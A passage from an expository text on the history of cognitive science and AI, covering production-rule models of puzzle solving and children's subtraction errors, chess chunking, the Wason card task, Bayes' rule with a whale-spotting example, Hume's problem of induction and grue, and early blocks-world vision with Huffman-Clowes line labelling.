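1. In the last column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries to the next column.
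2. In the second column, O + E ends in O again. That requires E to be 0, or 9 with 1 carried in. Since T is already 0, E is 9.
3. L + L plus the carried 1 is odd, so R is odd. The first column makes R greater than 5. Since 9 has gone, R is 7.
4. A + A ends in 9, so it must include a carried 1, and A is 4. For L + L + 1 to end in 7 and carry 1, L has to be 8.
5. The first column is now 5 + G + 1 = 7, so G is 1.
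6. The digits 2, 3 and 6 are left. N + 7 has to end in B and carry 1, so N is 6 and B is 3, which leaves 2 for O.

People who solve the puzzle fill in the letters in roughly this order, which is evidence that they work on one thing at a time and go first to the column with the fewest possibilities. But it is weak evidence of which program they follow, because the puzzle largely dictates the order, and any solver that avoided guessing would work in a similar way.

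The book therefore tried to account for the finer detail of one student's transcript. Newell and Simon modelled the student with a little over a dozen production rules. One was roughly "if a letter has just received a digit, find a column containing that letter and work on it". The rules reproduced most of the student's steps. Newell and Simon wrote them with the transcript in front of them, so the fit shows that a small set of rules can summarise what this student did. It doesn't show whether the same rules would predict the student's steps on another puzzle, or anyone else's steps.

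### Children's subtraction

Mistakes make a better test, since many different procedures give the right answer to a sum but few give the same wrong one. A child who writes 52 − 37 = 25 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column: 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. A simplified set of production rules for subtraction shows how this could come about:

- If the bottom digit is larger than the top digit, borrow.
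- If you are borrowing, add ten to the top digit.
- If you are borrowing, take one from the top digit in the next column to the left.
- If there is nothing left to do to a column, write down the difference between its two digits.

Without the first rule, the child never borrows. The last rule still gives 5 as the difference between 2 and 7, so the child answers 25. None of the rules in the set is false, and the child follows each one correctly.

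However, a child who had the first rule but lacked the third would also write 25, since 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. Other problems separate the two errors:

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrows but never takes one away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 23 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 54 − 38 | 16 | 24 | 26 |
| 91 − 38 | 53 | 67 | 63 |

For this reason, the researchers who studied these errors wanted a model to reproduce all of a child's answers on a test, right and wrong. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton borrowed the word "bug" from programming for a small, consistent fault in a child's procedure. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) explains that a diagnosis of a particular bug predicts which problems the child will get wrong and every digit of the wrong answers. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that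 a program that automated the diagnosis found 76 subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils. Children also make slips, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5 when they know better, and the researchers treated these as noise.

Young and O'Shea (1981) tested a production-rule model on more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds. Leaving out rules, or adding rules from other kinds of arithmetic, accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that were not slips in number facts. This is a strong result for such a simple model, but the share of all errors is smaller, and exact rules have particular trouble with number-fact slips. A program that contains "7 − 3 = 4" will write 4 every time, whereas a child who knows the same fact will occasionally write something else.

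Brown and VanLehn objected that a theorist who can delete or replace any rule can imitate a great many errors, including ones no child makes, so the real explanation is whatever led the theorist to choose a particular edit. They proposed that a child with an incomplete procedure sometimes reaches a step that cannot be carried out and improvises, for example by skipping the step or doing it somewhere else.

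VanLehn illustrates this with 365 − 109. The child has to take one from the 6 to get enough units, which gives 256, but some children take it from the 3 and write 166. All their textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, such as 65 − 19, in which the column to take from is both the next one along and the leftmost. A child who remembers both descriptions will get stuck on a three-column problem, because no column fits both. Keeping only "leftmost" gives 166, keeping only "next one along" gives 256, and not taking one from any column gives 266. One pupil's test contained all three responses. A fixed faulty rule would not produce this pattern, but a pupil improvising different repairs for the same stable gap would.

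In this account, the child subtracts by following rules but learns the rules by induction. The textbook examples were all correct, but they fit two different rules for borrowing. Later work has kept the idea that errors come from small changes to correct procedures. *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals* attributes most errors to leaving something out or applying a procedure too widely, and uses differences in practice to explain why some problems produce more errors than others.

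### What a chess master sees

Newell and Simon also recorded a chess player thinking aloud. *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (Newell and Simon, 1964) compared the transcript with the programs of the day. It drew on research by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had studied how players from good club level up to grandmaster choose a move. There was no sign that a player considered more than about a hundred positions, even in fifteen minutes of analysis. Players don't mention every position they consider, but Newell and Simon thought the true figure could be at most double. Deep Blue, a later chess computer, could examine a hundred positions in less than a millionth of a second.

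Chess players and programs both looked ahead, and both judged a position mainly at the end of a line of moves. But a player would typically follow one line, return to the starting position and examine the same line again more carefully, which few programs did. The players' judgements were also simpler than a program's formula. They often mentioned a single advantage, such as an open file, and seldom weighed several points for and against. Sometimes they declared a position won, and Newell and Simon could not tell what feature of the board had led them to say so. Newell and Simon concluded that programs that examined tens of thousands of positions were almost certainly not playing as people do.

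De Groot found that chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead. The masters spent their time on good moves, while the weaker players spent much of theirs working out the consequences of bad ones. The masters stood out on a memory test, in which they could set up a position again almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with one master, one class A player (a strong amateur) and one beginner. Each looked at a board for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. On middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. When the same pieces were scattered at random, playing strength made no difference and all three players did worse than the beginner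 had done on the real positions, so the master did not simply have a better memory.

The master complained that some of the real positions looked unreasonable or came from the middle of an exchange. On nine calmer positions from master games, he placed 81 per cent of the pieces correctly, against 49 and 33 per cent for the other two players. He recognised four of the nine games, but scored only slightly better on those (83 per cent) than on the rest (79 per cent).

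Chase and Simon proposed that a chess master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, where a beginner sees single pieces. If short-term memory holds about five items, and each item is a chunk of four or five pieces, a master can remember more than twenty pieces without having a larger short-term memory than other people. To identify the chunks, they timed players as they placed the pieces and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. They also had players copy a board in plain view and treated the pieces placed after each glance as one chunk.

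Three players is a small sample, although the results agreed closely with de Groot's. The claim about random boards has since needed some correction. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon analysed the accumulated studies and found that stronger players do slightly better on random boards too. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 2017 follow-up by Giovanni Sala and Gobet that covered 45 studies and 1,401 people in fields including bridge, music and programming. Experts had an overall advantage with scrambled material, though not a reliable one in every field. This correction favours the chunk theory, because the advantage must come from small patterns. A random arrangement can contain a few familiar groups by accident, but it does not contain a familiar opening or plan.

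It is less clear how much these patterns matter in actual play. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared top grandmasters' games at normal speed, about three minutes a move, with their games at less than thirty seconds a move. A computer counted 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones. Chabris and Hearst concluded that calculating ahead is more important than Chase and Simon had allowed. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew the opposite conclusion, because blunders had risen by only 36.5 per cent when the players lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time. He also pointed out that nobody had said in advance how large a rise either theory predicted. Without such predictions, this evidence does not seem to settle the question. In Gobet's own computer model, masters recognise patterns at every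 step of their search, and they search somewhat deeper on average than weaker players do.

Even in a game with exact rules, a chess master's search depends on perception, and masters are better than amateurs largely because of what they perceive before they start searching. In Chase and Simon's account, practice replaces slow, deliberate deduction with "fast, unconscious perceptual processing". A production rule can express the result, with a pattern of pieces as its condition and a promising move as its action. But the player has to learn a very large number of these patterns from experience (Gobet's model used 150,000 to approximate a grandmaster), and the move a pattern suggests may be bad. These models also start with a list of pieces and squares, so they don't explain how the player gets from light on the retina to "white knight on f3".

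### Deduction itself

If people follow the rules of logic anywhere, it should be in problems that have nothing to them except logic. In 1966 the British psychologist Peter Wason devised one that has become the most studied puzzle in the psychology of reasoning. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are:

```
E     K     4     7
```

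The rule is "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 cannot break it, since the rule does not forbid a consonant with an even number. When Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled four experiments on problems of this kind in 1970, only 5 of the 128 participants had chosen the two right cards:

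| Cards chosen | People |
|---|---|
| E and 4 | 59 |
| E only | 42 |
| E, 4 and 7 | 9 |
| E and 7 (correct) | 5 |
| Other combinations | 13 |

The result depends heavily on what the rule is about. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine checking the rule "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". The cards showed a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The problem has the same "if P then Q" form as the one with letters and numbers, so a reasoner who used only the form should find the two equally hard. The tasks are not quite the same, though, because the students were looking for people who might be breaking a law, and nothing they found could show that the law itself was false.

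Content also affects how people judge arguments. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument was: no nutritional things are inexpensive; some vitamin tablets are inexpensive; therefore some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. This is valid, but most people doubt the conclusion. Another was: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises would allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Across the experiments, people accepted these proportions of the conclusions:

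| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

On average, people accepted valid arguments 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones. The believability of the conclusion had a larger effect, 47 points, and people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this effect belief bias, and a formal system should exclude it.

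Psychologists have responded in three main ways. Lance Rips defended the idea of a mental logic. His program, described in *The Psychology of Proof* in 1994, works forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion, much as the Logic Theorist used known theorems and subgoals, but its rules are closer to everyday inference. Modus ponens is one of these rules, but the program has no rule for "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P", so it has to prove this inference by supposing P and finding a contradiction. People find this inference harder than modus ponens, as the theory predicts. In the card problem, modus ponens applies directly to the E, while seeing why the 7 must be turned over takes the longer argument. Explaining why so many people choose the 4 requires a further assumption, for example that they read the rule as also meaning "if even, then vowel".

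Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by imagining situations in which the premises are true, which he called mental models, and checking whether the conclusion holds in them, without using rules of inference at all. This resembles ruling out possible worlds, except that people have limited memory and usually imagine only some of the possibilities. Given "if vowel, then even", they picture only a card with a vowel and an even number, which would lead them to choose the E and the 4. The theory can also explain much of belief bias, if people stop looking for counterexamples once they reach a conclusion they like. But it has trouble with the valid arguments, because people rejected nearly half of those with unbelievable conclusions even though there were no counterexamples to find.

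In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that the usual choice of cards is sensible, because people treat the problem as one of gathering evidence. Take the rule "anyone who ate the mushrooms is ill". Suppose that 10 per cent of the guests at a wedding ate the mushrooms and 20 per cent are ill, and that an investigator thinks it equally likely that the rule holds and that the mushrooms have nothing to do with the illness. She can question one guest. The last column shows how much she can expect to learn, on a scale where 1 would settle the matter:

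| Guest | Question | Chance of "yes" if the rule holds | Chance of "yes" if there is no link | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate the mushrooms (like E) | Are you ill? | 100% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Is ill (like 4) | Did you eat them? | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Is well (like 7) | Did you eat them? | 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Did not eat them (like K) | Are you ill? | 11% | 20% | 0.01 |

A healthy guest who ate the mushrooms would refute the rule. But most healthy guests did not eat them whether or not the rule holds, so questioning one will probably reveal very little. After someone who ate the mushrooms, the best person to question is someone who is ill. This matches Wason's problem, where people tend to choose E and then 4. This ranking depends on both properties being uncommon, and Oaksford and Chater argued that the properties people make rules about normally are.

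If they are right, people treated the experiment's deductive problem as an inductive one. But Wason's rule concerned only the four cards on the table, so turning over the 4 could not help test it. The theory therefore has to assume that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger pack, despite the instructions. It also predicts that people's choices will change when an experimenter makes vowels or even numbers more common, but experiments testing this have had mixed results.

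## What do proof, arithmetic and chess have that perception and learning lack?

In *The Laws of Thought* (2026), Griffiths explains where logic-based models succeeded and where they failed by distinguishing problems that supply all the information needed to solve them from problems that don't. Wason's card problem is of the first kind, though most people who were given it got it wrong. Recognising faces and following conversations are of the second kind. People do both all day, although the light and sound that reach them fit more than one interpretation.

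On the SuperDataScience podcast in February 2026, he gave adding 2 and 3 and finding x when x + 2 = 5 as examples of deductive problems, because the information given leaves only one possible answer. His examples of inductive problems included working out what is in front of you from the light on your retina, interpreting a noisy voice, guessing what people are thinking from what they do, and learning a language. In the book, according to a 2026 review in American Scientist, he also mentions deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

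The tasks that suited logic-based models start from known facts, proceed by known rules and end in a result that someone can check. A chess player sees the whole board and knows how every piece moves. As Griffiths points out in Into the Impossible's *Princeton Scientist*, each side has 20 possible first moves, so there are 400 possible positions after one move each, few enough for a person to list. Both players can see when the game has ended in checkmate. A child learning a language, by contrast, starts from other people's sentences and has to work out the rules, with no finished grammar to check hers against. Someone looking at a cup can check what they see by reaching for it, but touch only supplies more evidence. On Brain Inspired, Griffiths said that researchers put a lot of effort into trying to "shoehorn" problems like these into deduction.

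Griffiths, in *From Descartes to Deep Learning*, also argues that logic fell short because concepts have fuzzy edges. Someone who knows an object's exact height and width may still hesitate over whether to call it a cup or a bowl. More information about the object would not help, so this hesitation is not uncertainty about the facts, and the argument about deduction and induction does not explain it.

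### When the remaining worlds disagree

We can state the difference between the two kinds of problem exactly using possible worlds. A statement follows from the premises if it is true in every possible world where the premises are true. If it is true in some of those worlds and false in others, neither it nor its negation follows.

Suppose a lookout knows that if there is a whale at the surface, there is a spout of vapour. That leaves three possibilities: a whale with a spout, a spout without a whale, and neither. If she sees no spout, only the last is possible, so she can deduce that there is no whale. If she sees a spout, the first two are possible, since a wave breaking on a rock could have caused it. Logicians call it a fallacy to conclude from the spout that there is a whale, because the conclusion does not follow. But a lookout who reported only what she could deduce from this rule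 would never report a whale.

The lookout who deduced that there was no whale won't have to retract that conclusion when she learns more, unless one of her premises was false, because a new premise can only remove worlds. But the lookout who guessed that there was a whale may change her mind when she finds a rock on the chart, and again when she sees a tail.

### Weighting the worlds

To say more than this, the lookout has to treat some of the remaining worlds as more likely than others. She can give each world a weight, a number for how strongly she believes it is the real one, with the weights adding up to 1. On Mindscape, Griffiths described probability theory as an extension of logic in this sense.

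Suppose a whale is at the surface in 20 of 1,000 moments like this one. The lookout sees a spout in 90 per cent of those 20, and in the rest the whale is between breaths. In 5 per cent of the 980 moments without a whale at the surface, a breaking wave looks just like a spout.

| | Spout | No spout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No whale | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

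When she sees a spout, she can rule out the 933 moments without one. She has learned nothing that distinguishes among the other 67, so they keep their relative weights. A whale is present in 18 of them, so the probability of a whale is 18/67, or about 27 per cent.

The same steps work for any hypothesis h and evidence e. The probability of h before considering the evidence is its prior, P(h), which here is 0.02. The probability of the evidence if h is true is the likelihood, P(e | h), which here is 0.9. Multiplying them gives the total weight of the worlds in which h and e are both true. After ruling out the worlds in which e is false, we divide by the weight of everything left, P(e), so that the weights add up to 1 again:

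P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

For the lookout, this is 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.067, or 0.27 as before. The result is called the posterior, and the formula is Bayes' rule. Since P(e) is the same for every hypothesis, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

A spout is eighteen times as likely with a whale as without one, but whales are so rare that the lookout should still think this one is probably spray. Enough evidence, however, can overcome even a tiny prior. Griffiths's example is Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", in which the detective works out that the killer was an orangutan. Suppose he starts by thinking a human killer is a million times more likely. Witnesses heard a voice in a language they could not identify, which is, say, 10 times as likely if the killer was an orangutan. The tufts of orange hair at the scene are 1,000 times as likely,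 and entry through a window that a person could hardly have reached is 500 times as likely. If the clues are independent once we know who the killer was, we can multiply these figures to get five million. The odds are now five to one in favour of the orangutan, although no single clue came close to outweighing the prior.

### Deduction as a special case

If whales always spout, the likelihood is 1 and the first row of the table becomes 20 and 0. The probability of a spout given a whale is then 20/20, or 1, which is modus ponens. The probability of a whale given no spout is 0/931, or 0, compared with 2/933 under the original figures. This is the deduction the lookout made earlier. Deduction is the special case of probability in which the premises have a probability of 1 and every world that conflicts with them has a probability of 0.

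These deductions don't depend on the priors. If there were a whale in 500 of the 1,000 moments instead of 20, the absence of a spout would still rule out a whale. But when the lookout does see a spout, the probability of a whale depends heavily on the priors. It is 20/69, or 29 per cent, if there is a whale in 20 of the moments, and 500/525, or 95 per cent, if there is a whale in 500.

Someone can apply modus ponens by looking only at the form of the sentences. Bayes' rule also needs probabilities, and the form of "there is a spout" contains no information about how common whales are. Griffiths describes this as the drawback of extending logic with probabilities, because the probabilities have to reflect what a person knows about the world.

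Evidence also cannot change a probability of 0 or 1. A lookout who gave whales a prior of 0 would still have a posterior of 0 after any number of spouts, because 0 multiplied by anything is 0. Similarly, a program that stores beliefs only as true or false cannot record that a spout has made a whale more likely.

### Why a faster computer would not help

Evidence can leave several worlds open for three reasons, and variations on Griffiths's equation x + 2 = 5 show how they differ.

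- **Noise.** Someone has smudged the page, and the 5 could be a 6. Now x is either 3 or 4, and a cleaner copy would show which.
- **Many causes with the same effect.** The page is perfectly clear, but it reads x + y = 5. Even if x and y are whole numbers and neither is negative, six pairs fit. A cleaner copy makes no difference. A different kind of information might, such as the fact that x is one more than y, which leaves only 3 and 2.
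- **A general rule inferred from a finite number of examples.** The page shows 1, 2, 4, 8 and asks for the next number. If each number is double the last, the answer is 16. But these are also the largest numbers of pieces you can get from a cake with no cuts, one, two and three straight cuts, and with four cuts the most you can get is 15.

More examples do not remove the third kind of uncertainty. If we number the places in the list from 0, doubling gives 2ⁿ in place n. The rule 2ⁿ + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) also gives 1, 2, 4, 8, because the added term is 0 in the first four places, but it gives 40 in the fifth. Adding twice that term gives 64, and other multiples give endlessly many more rules that fit the first four numbers. If the fifth number turns out to be 16, we can multiply the added term by (n − 4), and the rules will then fit all five numbers but give different sixth numbers.

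Noise, ambiguity and finite data often occur together. An image, a stretch of speech or a record of events can be noisy and have several possible causes, and a child infers a grammar from a finite number of sentences, some of them unclear.

If x and y are non-negative whole numbers and x + y = 5, a computer can list the six possible pairs, and one a million times faster would list the same six sooner. Ruling out any of them requires more information, because calculation can only show what is true in the possibilities that remain.

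A chess player is uncertain for another reason. The position and the rules determine whether White can force a win, but the tree of moves is too large for the player to search. As Griffiths said on Mindscape, someone with unlimited mental resources could reason to the end of every choice and would not need subgoals. Endgame tables like the ones Deep Blue used remove this uncertainty for positions with only a few pieces.

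Perception and learning also require a great deal of computation, because there may be a huge number of hypotheses to weigh. Griffiths, on the Brain Inspired podcast, called this kind of inference "incredibly hard" to carry out in full. A faster computer could consider more hypotheses and get closer to the correct posterior. But the correct posterior in the lookout's case is 27 per cent, so the lookout would remain uncertain even with unlimited computation.

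### Hume's problem

The figure of 27 per cent depended on knowing how often whales had surfaced in the past. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason we have to think that the past is any guide to cases we have not observed. In his example, all the bread I have eaten has nourished me, so I expect the next loaf to do the same. That expectation assumes that cases I have not observed resemble those I have. *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson's step-by-step account of Hume's argument, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. Hume argued that neither of the two available kinds of argument could support it.

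The first kind, which Hume called demonstrative, establishes only what cannot be false without contradiction, and I can suppose without contradiction that nature changes and the next loaf poisons me. The second kind argues from experience. Nature has been uniform so far, but to conclude from this that it will stay uniform, I would have to assume that the future resembles the past, which is what I was trying to show. Hume thought that habit, rather than reasoning, led people to make such inferences, but he did not think they could or should stop.

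Philosophers have proposed many answers to Hume's problem, and some think it has none. In the second half of the twentieth century, many came to believe that Bayes' rule solved it. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, identifies Colin Howson's 2000 book as the classic defence of this view. Howson took the problem to be explaining what makes an inductive inference sound, and held that probability theory does this by supplying a logic of consistent reasoning. Like the rules of deduction, Bayes' rule does not supply its own premises. It leaves open which probabilities a person should start with, so two people who reason consistently can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

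### Green and grue

A learner who gives every possible world the same weight cannot learn from experience. Suppose there are 100 emeralds, each either green or blue, and a learner who wants to avoid prejudice gives the same weight to every possible sequence of colours. She examines 99 emeralds, and all of them are green. Only two sequences remain, one in which the last emerald is green and one in which it is blue. Both had the same weight at the start and still do, so the probability that the last emerald is green is one half, as it was before she looked at any of them.

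A second learner also spreads her weight evenly, but over the possible numbers of green emeralds, from 0 to 100, instead of over sequences. Only one sequence has 100 green emeralds, so it gets all the weight for that number. A hundred sequences have 99 green emeralds, one for each position of the blue emerald, so each gets a hundredth of the weight for that number. After 99 green emeralds, the all-green sequence therefore has 100 times the weight of the sequence that ends in blue, and the learner is about 99 per cent sure that the last emerald is green.

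The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty in 1955 by inventing the colour word *grue*. In a version of his definition adapted to this example, an emerald is grue if it is one of the first 99 examined and is green, or if it is not one of them and is blue. All 99 emeralds examined so far are green, so they are all grue too. A third learner uses the second learner's method, except that she gives equal weight to each possible number of grue emeralds. She ends up about 99 per cent sure that the last emerald is grue, and therefore blue.

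In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober divides the puzzle into two questions, how the observations bear differently on "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and how they bear differently on the two predictions about the next emerald. Bayes' rule gives a precise answer to the first. The first 99 emeralds are certain to be green under either hypothesis, so both likelihoods are 1 and the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors. Someone who thought the green hypothesis a thousand times more plausible before seeing any emeralds will still think it exactly a thousand times more plausible after seeing 99.

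Goodman pointed out that whether a color word's definition mentions the order in which people examine emeralds depends on which words we start with. We define "grue" using "green" and "blue", so its definition mentions the order and the word seems artificial. Let "bleen" mean blue for the first 99 emeralds and green afterwards. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as grue for the first 99 and bleen afterwards, and object to our word for the same reason. We may have excellent reasons to prefer "green", such as what we know about how other gemstones behave, but those reasons did not come from the 99 emeralds, and the observations of other gemstones also fit grue-like hypotheses.

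People with different priors often come to agree as they see more evidence. Here, examining the hundredth emerald would settle the matter. But if there were more emeralds, another hypothesis, in which the colour changes later, would fit everything observed so far just as well. People come to agree only when the hypotheses make different predictions about something they have already observed.

Any learner that draws conclusions beyond the evidence therefore needs something like a prior, though not necessarily an explicit list of probabilities. An animal or machine that sees 99 green emeralds and expects the next one to be green is favouring some hypotheses over others that fit the evidence equally well. Researchers call this preference inductive bias. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it may come from other experience, a preference for simple hypotheses, or innate limits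 on which hypotheses the learner considers.

Critics of Bayesian models worry that a theorist who can choose any prior can explain any behaviour. One reply is to measure the prior independently. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum did this in 2006 by comparing people's predictions about everyday quantities, such as film takings and cake baking times, with the real distributions. Many proposed priors can't be checked against comparable records, so they are themselves hypotheses about people and need to be tested with new predictions.

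### Adding premises

A defender of logic-based models could reply that any induction becomes a deduction once we add the missing premise. If the lookout adds "if there is a spout, there is a whale", she can deduce from the spout that there is a whale. If I add "bread of this kind always nourishes", I can deduce that the next loaf will nourish me. Both arguments are valid, and we can rely on them if we know the extra premise. In a bay where only a whale could produce a spout, the lookout's problem is deductive.

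Adding a premise that would guarantee the conclusion gains nothing when we do not know whether the premise is true, because given the evidence, it is never more probable than the conclusion. The lookout's table had 67 moments with a spout, of which 18 had a whale. The premise "if there is a spout, there is a whale" is true in exactly those 18, so once she has seen the spout, the premise and the conclusion both have a probability of 27 per cent. The same limit applies to a different premise, perhaps about the rocks or the weather. If that premise and the spout together guarantee a whale, the premise can be true in at most 18 of the 67 moments, since the other 49 had no whale.

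A general premise such as "nature is uniform" has the same problem. To predict the colour of the next emerald from it, we have to specify in what respect nature is uniform. A world where every emerald is green and a world where every emerald is grue are both uniform, but in different respects.

A more modest version of the reply does work. Henderson describes attempts to deduce only that a conclusion is probable. Hume's point about contradiction does not rule these out, because the next loaf could poison me even if it was very likely to nourish me. The lookout's calculation was a deduction of this kind. If the figures in the table are right, the probability of a whale must be 18/67. But the premises now include the prior, which she cannot learn from the spout.

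According to Griffiths, some researchers dealt with the missing premises by building toy worlds in which the problems were deductive. If the programmer leaves rocks out of such a world, only whales make spouts, and a program can deduce a whale from any spout. In the lookout's sea, a program using that premise would report a whale at all 67 spouts and be wrong about 49 of them.

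## Why can a scene not be deduced from an image?

An image contains much less information than the scene that produced it, so researchers who wanted computers to see had to simplify the scene. They built their toy world out of blocks with flat faces, sharp edges and plain surfaces.

### What an image leaves out

In a pinhole camera, light from each visible point of a scene travels in a straight line through the hole to the film. If a point is X metres to the right of the hole and Z metres in front of it, its position on the film depends only on X/Z. A point 1 metre to the right and 10 metres away lands in the same place as one 2 metres to the right and 20 metres away, as does every other visible point on the line through them and the hole. A square in the image fixes four such lines, one for each corner. A small square card nearby could have its corners on these lines, and so could a larger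 square card further away or any of infinitely many tilted cards that are not square.

A second eye helps because it sees the same point along a different line, and the two lines cross only once. But this requires working out which point in one image matches which in the other. Waltz (1972), in *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows*, noted this difficulty and added that depth information from two eyes or from moving around cannot explain how people understand photographs.

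Brightness is also ambiguous, because the light that reaches the camera from a matt surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. A pale wall that reflects 80 per cent of 30 units of light sends back 24 units, and so does a dark wall that reflects 30 per cent of 80 units. The light falling on a wall also depends on the wall's tilt. In 1996 Edward Adelson and Alex Pentland imagined asking a painter, a metalworker and a lighting designer to reproduce the same picture. The painter could do it with paint on a flat board, the metalworker by bending metal, and the lighting designer with lamps.

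### Early programs for seeing blocks

Lawrence Roberts wrote one of the first programs to recover solid objects from a photograph for his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (Roberts, 1963). One part turned the photograph into a line drawing and another interpreted the drawing. Mackworth (1976), in *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems*, explains that the second part used only three shapes: a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism. The program could stretch, turn and join these shapes. It looked for a group of lines arranged like part of one of the shapes, then calculated how to transform that shape so that its corners fell as close as possible to the corners in the drawing. If the fit was good, it removed those lines and started again on the rest.

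This determined everything about an object except its distance, because a small block nearby gives the same drawing as a large one far away. The program calculated the distance by assuming that the object stood on the ground. It also tried the cube before the other shapes, which could lead it to divide an object into the wrong parts. *How to See a Simple World* (Mackworth, 1975) worked through the program's steps for a wedge on top of a block and found that it would fail completely.

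Some researchers expected to move beyond blocks quickly. In *The Summer Vision Project*, a memo dated 7 July, Papert (1966) planned for MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". In July the system would analyse non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August it would move on to objects such as cigarette packets with writing on them, and then to tools and cups. Papert proposed rules that matched a pattern and then carried out an action, much like production rules.

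Adolfo Guzmán was one of the people assigned to identifying objects. His thesis two years later, *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene* (Guzman-Arenas, 1968), still dealt with blocks. It listed programs for removing shadows and finding missing lines among the unfinished parts of the system. His own program, SEE, started from a line drawing and grouped its regions into objects without using any stored shapes. For example, it treated three lines meeting in a Y as evidence that the three regions around them belonged to the same object. It normally required two pieces of evidence before joining two regions, so that one mistake would do no harm.

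SEE could separate blocks that partly hid one another, but adding one more block to a drawing it had analysed correctly could make it miss a cube. Mackworth describes how Guzmán kept adding and changing rules in response to counterexamples. Mackworth also describes a house-shaped drawing that could show one solid, a pyramid on a brick, or two wedges side by side, though SEE reported only the single solid.

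Guzmán knew that the problem was "inherently ambiguous", and proved it. In any drawing where every line is the boundary of a region, each region could be the base of a pyramid that points directly away from the viewer, with its other faces hidden behind the base. An ordinary drawing of a cube could therefore show three pyramids whose bases happen to line up. Nobody sees the pyramids, but the drawing is consistent with them, so a program needs further premises about what the world contains to deduce that it shows a cube.

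### Labelling the lines

In 1971 David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain independently found a good set of premises. They assumed that exactly three flat faces meet at every corner, and that the viewer is not standing in one of the rare places from which separate edges happen to line up. Each line can then have one of four labels:

- **Convex (+):** two visible faces meet in an edge that points towards the viewer, like the near edge of a box.
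- **Concave (−):** two visible faces meet in an edge that points away, like the line where a wall meets the floor.
- **Occluding:** a face ends at the line and hides whatever is behind it. This counts as two labels, because the nearer face can be on either side.

If the lines at a junction could have any labels, two lines would allow 4² = 16 combinations and three lines 4³ = 64. Huffman and Clowes went through the possible corners and found that very few of these combinations can occur:

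| Junction | Conceivable | Possible | The possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (two lines) | 16 | 6 | At least one line is occluding |
| Fork (a Y) | 64 | 5 | All convex, all concave, or one concave and two occluding |
| Arrow | 64 | 3 | Shaft + with occluding barbs, shaft + with − barbs, or shaft − with + barbs |
| T | 64 | 4 | The crossbar is occluding and the stem can have any label |

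The only other rule is that a line must have the same label at both ends. Here is how the method works on a drawing of one block:

```
          A
        /   \
      B       C
      | \   / |
      |   D   |
      E   |   F
        \ | /
          G
```

D is a fork. B, C and G are arrows, whose shafts are the lines to D. A, E and F are Ls.

1. An arrow's shaft is always convex or concave. All three lines at D are shafts, so none of them can be occluding, and D must be all convex or all concave.
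2. Suppose D is all concave. Every arrow then has a concave shaft, so its barbs must be convex. That would make both lines at A convex, but an L needs at least one occluding line. D must therefore be all convex.
3. Each arrow now has two possibilities left, with its barbs either both occluding or both concave. If two arrows had concave barbs, the L between them would have two concave lines, which is impossible. At most one arrow can have concave barbs.

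Researchers call this constraint propagation, because ruling out a label at one junction can rule out labels at its neighbours, and so on across the drawing. It leaves four interpretations of the block. If no arrow has concave barbs, the block is floating. If G has them, the block is standing on a floor, and if B or C has them, it is attached to a wall. Constraint propagation alone can't decide between the four, but a program that already knows there is only distant background around the block can deduce that it is floating.

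The method can also accept drawings of impossible objects. Mackworth points out that it does not require a surface to be flat all the way across, so it finds labels for the Penrose triangle.

### Shadows

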